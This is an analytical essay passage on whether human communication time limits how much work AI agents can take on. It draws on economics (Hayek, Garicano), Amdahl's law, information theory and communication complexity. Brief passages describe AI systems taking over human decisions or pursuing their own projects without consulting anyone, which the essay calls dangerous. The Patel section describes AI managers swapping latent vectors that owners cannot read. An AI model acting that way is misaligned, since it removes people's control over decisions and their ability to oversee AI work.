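Economists had this argument long before there were AI agents. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that no one person ever has all the relevant information about what people want and what resources exist. If a planner did have it, he wrote, finding the best plan would be purely a matter of logic. But much of this information is knowledge of the "particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. A planner could be arbitrarily good at logic and still lack this knowledge.

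Hayek's solution was to leave the decision to the person on the spot, who also needs to know something about the rest of the economy. Prices supply this information in very compressed form. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users economise without needing to know which happened. So although those who think communication is the limit can naturally cite Hayek, he also showed how much people can coordinate through a very narrow channel. Hayek also thought that local knowledge couldn't be passed to a central authority in statistical form, because statistics lump together things that differ in detail. That point is weaker now that a shipping company's database can list every container.

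In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot readily put into words, which makes it hard to pass on even in person. We can recognise a friend's face among a million others, for example, but usually can't say how. Polanyi added that the police can get some of this knowledge out of a witness by showing a large collection of noses, mouths and other features, because the witness can pick out the closest matches much better than they can describe the face.

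The director is often in the same position. She may recognise at once that a slide will annoy the chairman but be unable to state a rule that would have prevented it, so a longer brief won't help much. An agent could use the police method and show her three versions of the slide to choose from. This takes her some time, but less than trying to explain.

Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle for AI than it was for earlier software, which could follow only rules that somebody had written down. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, argue that because modern AI learns from examples, it can pick up knowledge that nobody can state. They describe this knowledge as codifiable to machines but not to humans. A system can learn to recognise faces from millions of photographs without being told how, but it is less clear that it can learn a particular chairman's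 tastes from the four meetings he has attended.

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation, used these ideas to help explain where people solve problems. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), he defined the stickiness of information as the cost of moving it to a given place in a form that a given person can use. Information may be sticky because it is tacit, because there is a lot of it, or because the recipient lacks the background to understand it. People tend to solve a problem where the sticky information is, and if two places each hold some, the work goes back and forth between them. If that becomes too expensive, people either split the problem into parts that each need information from only one place, or spend money to make some of the information easier to move.

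Custom computer chips are one of his examples. Manufacturers knew how to make circuits, and customers knew what the circuits had to do. Manufacturers put much of their design knowledge into software that customers used to design their own chips, so the two sides didn't have to keep exchanging questions.

The same patterns apply to the board deck. The director and her agent can pass drafts back and forth, or she can write the strategy slide herself and leave the financial ones to the agent. Recording the firm's meetings, as the essay recommends, would make some of the information less sticky. But an AI system's skills cost almost nothing to copy, so von Hippel's argument suggests taking the system to the information, by having the agent work inside the director's files and email instead of waiting for her to send it things. His argument also gives the other side some support, because stickiness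 depends partly on the recipient, and a more capable recipient may need less explanation of the same facts.

### How many workers can one expert help?

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) proposes that firms have layers because communication takes time and effort. If it is difficult to match each problem with someone who knows the answer, production workers should learn to handle the common or easy problems and pass the rare or hard ones to specialists. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

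In a simple version of Ide and Talamàs's model, each worker takes on one problem per unit of time, say a day. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, every difficulty is equally likely, and a worker with knowledge *z* can solve any problem easier than *z*. A worker with *z* = 0.5 therefore solves half of her problems and takes the other half to an expert, called a solver. If the expert can solve the problem, she explains the solution, and the worker produces one unit of output. Otherwise the worker produces nothing that day.

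Each request takes up a fraction *h* of the expert's day, even if it turns out that she can't help. This is where tacit knowledge comes in: she can't write out instructions in advance, and neither of them knows whether she has the answer until the worker has told her the problem. If she supports *n* workers, they bring her *n* × (1 − *z*) requests a day, so her day is full when

*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1.

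If each request takes a tenth of her day and the workers have *z* = 0.5, she can support 20 of them. Without her, they would solve ten problems a day. If her knowledge is 0.8, they solve 16 with her help, so she adds six. If she knew everything, she would add ten. If her knowledge stayed at 0.8 but she could hear and answer each request in half the time, she could support 40 workers and add 12. So beyond a certain point, she helps more by communicating faster than by knowing more.

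More capable workers also raise the limit. With *z* = 0.9 they need help only one time in ten, and the same expert can support 100 of them. At 0.99 she could support 1,000. In Garicano's framework, the time communication takes therefore sets a fixed limit on how many workers an expert can help only if their skill stays the same. Those who think intelligence is enough could use the same equation, since it doesn't determine how close to 1 an AI worker's knowledge might get.

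The result also depends on a request taking much less time than doing the job. *The Turing Valley* (2024) examines a case where a problem referred by the AI takes as much of a person's time as one she works on alone. Referrals then change which problems she handles, but not how many. They can still make her more useful if she is better at the problems the AI fails on than at problems in general, for example if she can solve 60% of its failures but only 40% of all problems. But she couldn't supervise 20 agents at once, and neither could a director who had to rebuild each slide to check it.

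### When the workers are AI agents

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to this economy, all with the same level of knowledge. In the main version, an agent can do whatever a person with that knowledge could, either taking on problems as a worker or answering questions as a solver. They assume that computing power is abundant relative to human time, so some agents have no person to work with. Human time is therefore, by assumption, the binding constraint whenever people and AI work together. They justify the assumption by citing the long growth in computing power and a claim from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI models work 10 to 100 times faster than humans.

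The effect on people depends on the AI's level of knowledge. If it matches that of the former workers, the most knowledgeable experts switch to helping AI agents, and some of the better human workers move up to solve problems for others. The least knowledgeable people lose because they compete with AI for routine work and get help from less able experts. If the AI's knowledge matches that of the former experts, the least knowledgeable people gain because the AI can answer their questions cheaply. The most knowledgeable also gain because they can leave routine work to AI agents, but some former experts in the middle return to routine work.

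Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice. Such AI mostly helps the least knowledgeable people, since it answers their questions without competing for their jobs, but total output is lower than with autonomous agents. They expect the real effects to lie between those of the two versions. One of their examples is Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, which could automate much document review but couldn't argue a case in court.

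A simple example illustrates why an expert's time becomes so valuable. Suppose the agents have knowledge 0.8, a human expert has 0.9, and each request for help takes a tenth of her day. She can support 50 agents and raise their total daily output from 40 to 45. When computing power is plentiful, an agent rents for the 0.8 it could produce alone, so firms competing for the expert pay her the whole difference of five units a day, compared with the 0.9 she would earn working alone.

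Yet her time hardly limits the whole economy. Imagine a million such agents and 1,000 such experts. The experts can support 50,000 agents. The other 950,000 work alone and solve 80% of their problems, so total output is 805,000 units a day, compared with 800,000 if the agents got no help at all. In this example, human time limits how many of the hardest problems get solved, but more computing power can still increase total output almost regardless of how many experts are available.

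Ide and Talamàs's model leaves out most of the communication in the board deck, so this result doesn't rule out a communication limit. They note that the model doesn't explain where the opportunities for production come from. An agent already has a problem to work on, and nobody spends time telling it what they want. Nobody spends time on review, because a problem either gets solved or produces nothing. The only human time in the equation is spent answering requests for help. If each of the 950,000 unsupported agents also needed ten minutes a day from a person to set its task and check the result, that would take about 20,000 people working eight hours a day.

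### If the director were a machine

We can sort these arguments by asking which problems would remain if we replaced the director with an AI system that thinks as fast as her agent and never goes to meetings. Embiricos's problem would disappear, since neither system types. Ronacher's might remain, because if people still refused to treat a machine as accountable, some person would have to understand the work, however quickly the two systems finished it.

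In Garicano's equation, the number of workers an expert can support depends on how long a request takes relative to how long a worker needs for a problem. If everyone thought 1,000 times faster, an expert could still support only 20 workers. A firm could support 40 by running a second copy of an AI expert, but it can't copy a human one. A human expert's time would be even scarcer if the workers were faster than she is. If AI workers got through ten problems in the time a human worker takes for one, and needed help with the same share of them, she would still have time for only ten requests a day, so she could keep two workers busy instead of 20.

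Polanyi's argument would apply only partly to AI systems. An AI system may also have skills it can't put into words, but its developers can copy those skills by copying the whole trained network. They couldn't transfer skills this way to a system of a different design, which would have to learn them from examples, as people do. Von Hippel's argument depends on how much it costs to move information, which is usually very little between two machines on the same computer network.

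Hayek's argument and the essay's argument about missing context apply to any two minds that have seen different things. If the AI director were the only one who had heard why the client cancelled, the agent would still lack those three bits, but it could ask and get the answer in a fraction of a second. The director could also send a recording of the whole conversation, in case something else in it mattered, and the agent could go through all of it. A human director would have to remember the conversation, decide which parts were relevant, and find time to write them down. Dispersed knowledge explains why the director and the agent have to exchange information, but the delay comes mostly from the director being human.

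## The arithmetic of communication time

How much a slow person holds up a fast machine depends on how much of the job has to pass through that person. The same arithmetic applies inside computers. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, used it to argue against people who expected large gains from connecting many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in practice were "housekeeping", which managed the data and apparently had to run in sequence. A special-purpose design might halve this share but was very unlikely to reduce it by two-thirds. Even if everything else took no time, such a computer would therefore get through its work only five to seven times faster. The formula later derived from his argument is called Amdahl's law.

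### A ten-hour job

Suppose the finance director wants a report on a competitor, and writing it would take a person ten hours. With an AI agent, she spends an hour specifying what she wants, half an hour answering questions, and an hour reviewing the result, while the agent works for five hours in between. The job takes 7.5 hours, including 2.5 hours of her time. Leverage is the hours of human work replaced divided by the hours people spend directing and checking the system, so here it is 10/2.5 = 4.

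Write *a* for the human hours and *m* for the machine hours. If the stages follow one another and the machine becomes *k* times faster, the job takes *a* + *m*/*k* hours instead of *a* + *m*. The speedup is therefore

(*a* + *m*) / (*a* + *m*/*k*).

As *k* grows, *m*/*k* approaches zero and the speedup approaches (*a* + *m*)/*a*, which here is 7.5/2.5 = 3. If the agent did its five hours of work in five minutes, the whole job would take two hours and 35 minutes, a speedup of 2.9. Making the agent a million times faster than that would save at most another five minutes.

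A faster agent would deliver each report sooner, but it may not help the director get more done, because she can do something else while it works. If she spent eight hours a day directing jobs like this one, and could keep several going at once, she would complete 3.2 a day whether the agent needed five hours or five minutes for each.

The ceiling rises only if she spends fewer hours on each report. Suppose a second AI system checks the report almost instantly, and well enough that she no longer needs to. She now spends 1.5 hours per report, and leverage rises to 6.7. Then suppose she wants reports on 20 competitors and can use the same specification for all of them. The hour she spent on it comes to three minutes per report. She still spends half an hour answering questions about each one, so leverage is about 18. If the agent could also reuse her answers, she would spend 1.5 hours on all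 20 reports, which would replace 200 hours of work.

| Change (each row keeps the earlier ones) | Her hours per report | Leverage | Limit on speedup from the original 7.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Machine work cut to five minutes | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Review automated | 1.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Specification reused for 20 reports | 0.55 | 18 | 14 |
| Answers reused too | 0.075 | 133 | 100 |

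The last two gains are so large only because she no longer spends an hour reviewing every report. If she reused the specification and the answers but still did that review, leverage would stay below ten however many reports she ordered. *Work Agents* (2026) likewise notes that assessment, integration or human decisions may become the limiting stage as agents get better at carrying out work, and that improvements then have to address that stage.

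Amdahl's law describes the case where human hours stay fixed, but a more capable agent would probably reduce them too. If it needed half as much specification, asked half as many questions and left half as much to check, leverage would double from 4 to 8.

### Bigger jobs

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people who get a faster computer usually run a bigger problem on it. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The sequential part took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time, so Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to between 110 and 200. But they let the problems grow with the machine, and reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Loading a program takes about as long for a large simulation as for a small one, so almost all of the extra work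 could run in parallel.

The director would probably need more than 2.5 hours for a bigger study, because it would involve more choices that she cares about. If 2.5 hours were enough for a study of any size, she could ask for one that would take a person 100 hours and get a leverage of 40.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that human effort does grow with the size of the job. It treats a job as a series of decisions, some share of which are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide up the work. If each of these tasks takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, a job twice as large takes twice the human effort. Liang admits that this result is "essentially bookkeeping", since he has assumed most of it. He thinks it is less obvious that partial improvements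 never change the proportionality. In one of his simulations, a better agent that made fewer mistakes and caught 80% of them itself cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but doubling the job still doubled the effort.

Proportionality matters less than it may seem, though. If an hour of human effort went from supporting ten hours of work to supporting 10,000, effort would still be proportional to the size of the job, but leverage would be a thousand times higher. Liang accepts that even a tenfold improvement would be enormous by historical standards.

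Liang also seems to underestimate how quickly the need for checking could fall. He uses the "march of nines", AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase for the slow progress from 90% reliability to 99% and then 99.9%. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. For the work between checks to be error-free at least 80% of the time, a person would have to check it every 22 steps. Liang says that each further nine takes about as much engineering effort as the last, and concludes that checks become less frequent only slowly. But by his own formula, an agent with 99.9% reliability needs a check only every 223 steps, so each further nine makes checks about ten times rarer for about the same effort.

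Liang thinks his framework is most likely to fail if agents learn during a job. If the second decision had a 1/2 chance of being novel, the hundredth a 1/100 chance, and so on, the director would have to specify about seven of the first thousand decisions and only about two of the next nine thousand. In March 2026 he wrote that no current system learned this way, because agents don't update their underlying networks mid-task. But they can refer to earlier corrections while they work. If the director objects to a chart on page 2, the agent may not need telling again on page 50, so some of this saving is presumably available already.

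Some goals take almost no specification. One of Liang's examples is an order to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. He replies that people discover some preferences only when they see a proposal. They might reject an app that is barely legal or collapses in its sixth month. This seems right, but a person might have a dozen such objections to an app with 100,000 lines of code and not many more to one twice as long.

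People also spend time keeping each other informed, and AI could make this harder. In another of Liang's models, a team without AI finishes a large project fastest with 100 people. If agents cut the human effort per decision to a tenth, the fastest team has 18 people. Total human effort then falls by about 90%, but the project's duration falls by only 45%, because each person produces more work that the others have to take into account. Liang made up the figures, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict its size.

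### Leverage Laws

*Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) starts from the same ratio as the ten-hour example, dividing the human work that AI replaces by the time people spend on planning (mostly specification), interruptions and review. This is one author's proposal, and he hasn't measured any of its quantities.

He treats each stage as an exchange of information with a separate rate for each direction. Information goes into the system no faster than people can speak or type, and he puts the limit for speech at about 20 bits a second. Information comes out as fast as people can take it in. He thinks this direction has much more room for improvement, because the agent can replace a page of prose with a diagram. If a share α of *I* bits goes from the person to the system, the exchange takes

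α*I*/ρ<sub>in</sub> + (1 − α)*I*/ρ<sub>out</sub>,

where ρ<sub>in</sub> and ρ<sub>out</sub> are the two rates.

Suppose 80% of the information exchanged during planning goes from the person to the system, and people take in information twice as fast as they give it out. Doubling the input rate to the system, perhaps by speaking instead of typing, would shorten planning by 44%, while doubling the output rate would shorten it by only 6%. If the shares were reversed for review, doubling the input rate would save 17% of the time and doubling the output rate 33%. Loosmore proposes testing this by giving people either voice input or a denser display and timing each stage. If both changes saved about the same proportion of time in every stage, he would accept that the distinction was wrong.

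His next claim is that each task requires a certain amount of information, and the person can choose only when to supply it:

*I*<sub>task</sub> ≤ *I*<sub>planning</sub> + *I*<sub>interruptions</sub> + *I*<sub>review</sub>.

If the director forgets to mention in her brief that the chairman hates pie charts, she will have to say so when the agent asks, or when she finds one in the report. Loosmore calls the later stages "more expensive" at one point, which fits the common experience that changing a plan is easier than redoing the work. But he lists this comparison among the questions that still need measurement.

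He then imagines an agent with unlimited capability and a growing memory of what it has done with this person. He expects interruptions to disappear because the agent already knows the answers, and review to disappear because other systems take over the checking. The person still has to convey whatever is new about the task, so for a single task

maximum leverage = work replaced × human input rate / new information.

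At 20 bits a second, a person can convey 72,000 bits an hour. If the ten-hour report involved 7,200 bits of new information, the director would need at least six minutes to convey them, so leverage couldn't exceed 100, however intelligent the agent was.

The ceiling applies to one-off tasks. If a task recurs, a person needs to plan it only once, so the planning time per run shrinks towards zero. When one task creates smaller ones, most of what the person has already explained applies to them too. Loosmore therefore also measures leverage over a period, dividing the total work replaced in that period by the total hours the person spent. This measure has no per-task ceiling, but it still depends on earlier planning and on how quickly things change. If the director spent 1.5 hours setting up the competitor reports and then six minutes updating the instructions for each one, leverage would be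 57 after 20 reports and could never exceed 100.

### Does the new information have to come from a person?

Loosmore's formula for the information a task needs omits anything the agent finds by itself. If the agent needs the competitor's prices, for example, it can get them from the competitor's website without taking any of a person's time. In Wang and colleagues' model, a question waiting for a person's answer is withdrawn if the agent's own search succeeds first.

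The denominator of the ceiling should therefore include only the information that the agent can neither find nor infer. If it could find 90% of the 7,200 bits, the ceiling would rise from 100 to 1,000. Loosmore's claim that only faster human input can raise the ceiling on a task is true only if the amount a person has to supply is fixed. In some large jobs that amount is very small. When developers translate an existing program into another programming language, as happened with the JavaScript runtime Bun, the old program already shows what the new one has to do.

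Loosmore could reply that the website and the company's files count as part of the memory the agent shares with the director. The formula would then hold, but the most useful investment might be giving the agent access to more records.

His formula overestimates leverage in another way. Suppose the director has to make eight choices about the report, each with four equally likely options. Those choices amount to 16 bits, which take 0.8 seconds to convey at 20 bits a second, so by his formula leverage on a ten-hour report could reach 45,000. Nobody makes eight decisions about a report that fast, so for a task like this the limit would be how quickly she can think.

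A good memory also probably wouldn't eliminate interruptions and review. The developers in Park and colleagues' study discovered some of their preferences only when they saw the agent's work, so the agent couldn't have remembered them beforehand. Leaving information out early also doesn't always take up time later. The agent may guess correctly that the chairman hates pie charts, or the director may not care enough to change a pie chart.

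### What a better guess can save

Information theory shows more exactly how much communication an agent's intelligence can save. Suppose the report should focus on one of four responses to the competitor. Given everything the agent could know about the director, there is a 1/2 chance she wants to consider cutting prices, a 1/4 chance she wants to wait, and a 1/8 chance each that she wants to improve the product or buy the competitor. The agent finds out by asking her yes-or-no questions.

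If the agent asks about the most likely response first and works down the list, it needs one question half the time, two a quarter of the time, and three the rest of the time, for an average of 1.75. An agent that had the probabilities backwards would start by asking whether she wanted to buy the competitor, and would need 2.625 questions on average.

The general formula for the average length of a message is

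*H*(*p*) + *D*(*p*||*q*),

where *p* stands for the actual probabilities and *q* for the ones the receiver expects. *H*(*p*), called the entropy, is the average amount of information in the answer, here 1.75 bits. *D*(*p*||*q*), the relative entropy, is the extra cost of expecting the wrong thing. It is 0.875 bits for the agent with the backwards list, and zero for one whose expectations are correct. (Entropy often isn't exactly the number of questions, because nobody can ask three-quarters of a question. With many answers combined into one long message, the average can get as close to it as anyone likes.)

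A more intelligent agent has better expectations, so it can shrink the second term, but it can't make that term negative. To get below 1.75 bits, it needs side information, which is other knowledge that bears on the answer. Suppose an email reveals whether the director wants to consider cutting prices. Half the time, the agent then has nothing left to ask, and the rest of the time three responses remain and it needs 1.5 questions on average. The overall average therefore falls to 0.75. This average is usually written *H*(*X*|*S*), the entropy of the answer *X* once the receiver knows the side information *S*.

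No agent can do better than that on average if it has to get the answer right every time. Claude Shannon proved the basic version of this limit in 1948. If an occasional mistake is acceptable, the agent can stop asking once it is fairly sure, so it may need fewer bits.

Loosmore suggests defining a task's new information in much this way, as the entropy of the task description given what the agent already has. Liang starts with the total information in the task and subtracts what the agent can infer, which gives the same quantity. Neither can calculate it for an actual job, since nobody knows the true probabilities of what a director wants. If an agent asks her 30 questions, we can't easily tell whether it needed 30 answers or predicted her wishes poorly. The theory proves that there is a minimum amount of communication, but those who think intelligence is enough can still argue that this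 minimum is very low for most work.

### Two private calendars

In the last example, the director knew the answer and only had to convey it. Two parties may have to communicate more when each has only part of the information they need. Communication complexity is the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem together (Roughgarden, 2015, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*). It assumes no limit on how much computing each party can do, so its results also apply to a superintelligence.

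A standard problem in the field is set disjointness, which means deciding whether two lists have anything in common. Touchette, Lovitz and Lütkenhaus (2018), in *Practical Quantum Appointment Scheduling*, describe it as two people, Alice and Bob, looking for a time when both are free. Each has a private calendar with *n* slots. Alice could send Bob her whole calendar in *n* bits, one per slot, and he could then find a common slot or tell her that there isn't one.

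No cleverer conversation is certain to succeed with fewer than *n* bits. Consider the cases in which Bob is free exactly when Alice is busy. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them, one for each form Alice's calendar can take, and the right answer in all of them is that no common slot exists. Suppose two of these cases led to the same conversation. Each person's messages depend only on their own calendar and what they have heard so far, so pairing Alice's calendar from either case with Bob's from the other would produce the same conversation and the same answer. But Alice's two calendars differ in at least one slot, so at least one of these mixed pairs has a slot when both are free, and the answer for that pair would be wrong. Each case therefore needs its own conversation, and conversations of fewer than *n* bits can't distinguish 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases.

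Allowing Alice and Bob to toss coins and sometimes be wrong doesn't help much. According to Sağlam and Tardos (2013), in *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems*, Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger were the first to prove that the worst case still needs a number of bits proportional to *n*. Touchette and colleagues cite a result that any method using ordinary messages reveals at least 0.48*n* bits about the calendars. (Their own interest is in quantum messages, which can reduce this to roughly the square root of *n*.)

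Delegation can take the same form. Suppose there are a million possible plans. The agent knows which are feasible, the director knows which she would accept, and they want to find one that is both feasible and acceptable. In the worst case, they would have to exchange at least 480,000 bits. If the director supplied them all at 20 bits a second, she would need six hours and 40 minutes.

Real cases are rarely that bad. If each slot in both calendars is free with a probability of one half, independently of the others, Alice can suggest her free slots one at a time and will need two suggestions on average to find one that Bob can accept. The director's list of acceptable plans won't be random either, so she can reject thousands of plans at once by saying that she won't close the Leeds office.

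When the calendars are independent, so that Alice's reveals nothing about Bob's, even the hardest case needs only about the square root of *n* bits (*Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions*, 2026). For 10,000 slots, that is on the order of 100 bits instead of 10,000. Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck (2015), in *Correlation in Hard Distributions in Communication Complexity*, proved that if each calendar carries *k* bits of information about the other, the hardest case needs a number of bits proportional to √(*n*(*k* + 1)).

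The hardest cases involve calendars that are related. Two parents who take turns looking after a child are each free mostly when the other is busy, so they would have to compare almost every slot to find a time when both are free. Two colleagues with nearly identical calendars would find one immediately.

Short lists are easier too. If Alice and Bob each have at most *k* free slots, the number of bits they need is proportional to *k*, however long the calendar is. Sağlam and Tardos describe a method in which both see the same sequence of random sets of slots. Alice names the first set that includes all her free slots, which takes about *k* bits, and Bob ignores any of his outside that set. If they have no slot in common, this removes about half of his list. Bob then names the first set that includes all his remaining slots, and Alice shortens her list in the same way. They repeat this until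 one list is empty, which means they have no common slot, or until the lists stop shrinking as expected, which means they probably have one.

The proofs also assume that each calendar is private. An AI system with access to both could compare a million slots without asking anyone, and ordinary calendar software already does this for colleagues who share their calendars. But Alice and Bob would still have to enter their appointments, and the system would have to know which appointments they were willing to move. Bob's calendar might show a lunch at one o'clock on Thursday but not that he would cancel it to see Alice.

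## Two other views: remove the people, or look to slower limits

Some people expect AGI to get around slow communication with humans by taking over the decisions as well as the work that follows from them. If AI systems attended Alice's and Bob's meetings for them, for example, it wouldn't matter whether Bob was willing to cancel his lunch. Others doubt that communication is the slowest step, because even an AGI that understood everyone perfectly would have to wait for cells to divide, concrete to set and legislatures to vote.

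### An economy that runs on compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI systems with enough computing power can do every kind of valuable work without "human input, guidance, or effort". Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into two types. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing; if the amount stayed fixed, its value would rise without limit. Energy production, logistics, science and decision-making might all be bottlenecks. Supplementary work is also useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. His examples include hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics.

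Within each kind of work, the contributions of people and AI add up. If *L* people and *Q* units of compute do some job, their total contribution is *L* + *Q*/α, where α is the compute needed to replace one person.

Suppose output is the square root of the product of analysis and decision-making, which makes both of them bottlenecks. Each unit of compute does one unit of analysis, and 100 people make all the decisions, contributing one unit each. With 10,000 units of compute, output is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000. Multiplying compute by 100 raises output only tenfold, to 10,000, because there are still 100 people deciding.

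Now suppose AI learns to make decisions too, and needs four units of compute to replace one person. The economy does best by splitting its resources equally between the two kinds of work, counting each person as four units. Output is then (*Q* + 400)/4, which comes to 2,600 with 10,000 units of compute and 250,100 with a million. People contribute 100 in both cases. Output has become linear in compute and labour, so doubling the compute almost doubles output.

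In the economy with 10,000 units of compute, using AI for decisions as well as analysis produces more than leaving all the decisions to people. One more decision-maker would add about 5 to output, while taking four units of compute away from analysis would reduce it by only 0.2. This gap widens as compute grows, so automating any bottleneck eventually becomes worthwhile. Restrepo proves that the same happens in a wide range of economies, although people alone may still do some of the supplementary work.

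Output then grows as fast as compute does. If AI also does the science, growth is faster by a factor of 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With compute growing at 20% a year and β equal to 2, output would grow at 30%. Output would explode only if compute did. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and a human brain between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. On those figures, all the computers together would match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers relies on data from 2023 and there are many more chips now, but compute could plausibly stay scarce long after AGI arrived.

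Restrepo leaves communication out of this economy by assuming at the start that the AI systems don't need it. If finding out what people want is a bottleneck and only people can do it, the first half of the example still applies, and a hundred times the compute brings ten times the output. His equations also treat valuable work as already identified, so nobody has to discover it. He does consider therapy, where patients might insist on a human, and argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available and "knows you perfectly", but to know a patient that well, it would almost certainly need the patient to tell it a great deal.

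Some people who expect AGI go further, and complain that economics trains its students to see AI as equipment that somebody operates. They have in mind systems that found companies, do research and run factories without an employer. Such systems would be like labour, because a growing population finds new things to do, and like manufactured products, because producing more of them makes each copy cheaper. More AGIs would earn more money, which would pay for more and cheaper AGIs. They point out that the human population grew from a few thousand to eight billion through a similar loop.

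One objection is that people buy things for their own enjoyment, and companies that spent everything on rockets nobody wanted would go bankrupt. The reply is that some billionaires already spend fortunes on rockets because they want rockets to exist, and an AI could pursue its own project in the same way. An economy like that could grow very fast without consulting anyone, but it would be dangerous, and it would be useful to people only by luck. If its owners wanted it to cure their diseases or build their houses, it would have to learn what they needed.

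### Firms made of copies

A less extreme proposal keeps the customers and shareholders human but automates everyone inside the firm. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Patel gives the example of Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't supervise 200,000 employees and learns about most of the company through filtered reports. An AI version of him could run as 30,000 copies, one for every middle manager, and read every proposed change to the code. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what the copies learned and send out new ones. Patel is only 25% sure that such firms would work roughly this way.

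AI systems will probably communicate with one another much faster than people do, because they read and write text far more quickly. They can also share skills without explaining them, since a copy of a trained network has all the original's skills, including the tacit ones. Patel therefore imagines copying whole teams that have worked well together.

He also expects AI systems to exchange latent representations, the lists of numbers in which a neural network encodes what it is processing. Choosing one word or word fragment from a vocabulary of about 131,000 conveys at most 17 bits. A list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each could hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much, though much of that capacity might be wasted. Systems with different designs would need to learn to read each other's lists, and even identical systems would probably need training to do it well. In a footnote, Patel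 considers a reason to keep using words, which is that having to compress a thought into a few of them may improve it.

He concludes that there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". That seems too strong even inside the firm, since copies that have worked on different things would still have to decide what to pass on. But better communication would make firms larger, according to the economist Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because it is costly to arrange every piece of work on the open market. A firm should grow if coordination inside it becomes much cheaper than trading with outsiders.

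However, copying spreads only information that one of the systems already has. If the agent working on the board deck has no information about why the client cancelled, its thousand copies have none either. Patel accepts that a firm of any size needs an outside measure of success, which in a market comes from profits and losses. Sales figures show what customers want, but slowly, and only for things the firm has already tried to sell. He also expects shareholders to have more trouble than they do today, because the AI managers would have all the information about the company and the owners would know "roughly nothing". The owners would then have the same difficulty checking the managers' work that the finance director has checking her agent's.

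### Customers are still people

If an AI doctor held a million ten-minute consultations a day and all its copies learned from each one, it would gain about 83 working years of experience every day. That experience should help it ask better questions, but each patient would still have to spend time describing the pain.

Agents on the customer's side could reduce the time people spend explaining what they need. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research picture every consumer with an assistant agent that has information about her preferences and circumstances, and every business with a service agent that deals with such assistants. One of their examples is a woman who stays with her tax preparer because she doesn't want to explain her finances again to someone else. If explaining them takes half an hour, getting quotes from ten preparers would take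 her five hours. With an assistant, she would need to explain them only once for it to approach all ten, or not at all if it already had her records.

Rothschild and colleagues think this depends on who controls the agents as well as how capable they are. Agents might talk freely across an open web, or a few large companies might confine them to "agentic walled gardens" that resemble today's app stores. A consumer who used three walled gardens might have to explain her finances three times. But the gardens could filter out fraudulent businesses or compensate her for mistakes, so she might choose them anyway.

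They expect attention to become less scarce, because an assistant can deal with millions of businesses on its user's behalf. Good human feedback on products and services would remain scarce, so they predict that a "preference economy" will replace the "attention economy". Their paper is a forecast and includes no measurements. Its reasoning seems right for facts and lasting preferences, which the user needs to state only once. It applies less well to a hotel she has never stayed in, because she can't tell her assistant whether she likes it until she has been there.

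### What intelligence can't hurry

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, rejects both the idea that a vastly capable AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would make little difference. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots, he writes, and we should likewise ask how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence. He lists five limits:

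- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, hardware and people
- the need for data
- intrinsic complexity, such as chaotic systems
- constraints from humans, such as laws and habits
- physical laws

The first item groups communication with people and experiments on animals together. One way to separate the two is to imagine that everyone could instantly learn whatever anyone else knew or wanted. Any delay that would then disappear is a communication delay. Cells would take just as long to grow, and factory foundations would take just as long to pour. Particle physicists would still lack the data to choose between their theories, because no one has it. But if a researcher lacks data because it sits in the records of 50 hospitals, the delay is mostly communication and permission. The limits set by complexity and physical laws would remain, as the pinball table showed.

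Clinical trials are slowed by both communication and biology. Explaining the risks to a patient and getting her consent might take an hour, while waiting to see whether the drug has side effects might take two years. Amodei thinks bureaucracy adds unnecessary time. Some of that time is also communication, as officials read documents and ask for more.

Sceptics about the power of intelligence emphasise that experiments take time and money. A physicist may know exactly what to try next and still wait four days for a shipment of metal, and then a month for the funding to buy more. Perfect communication wouldn't make the metal arrive sooner. It might speed up the funding, but a funder who fully understood the proposal could still have a better use for the money.

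A laboratory can sometimes save time by spending more money. Suppose it has to run eight experiments in sequence, each taking three weeks, and each has two possible results that determine what to do next. The sequence takes 24 weeks. Running every experiment it might need at the same time would take three weeks, but the laboratory would have to run 255 of them. This also works only if no experiment needs material that an earlier one produces. A more intelligent system could save time more cheaply by finding a route that needs only four experiments.

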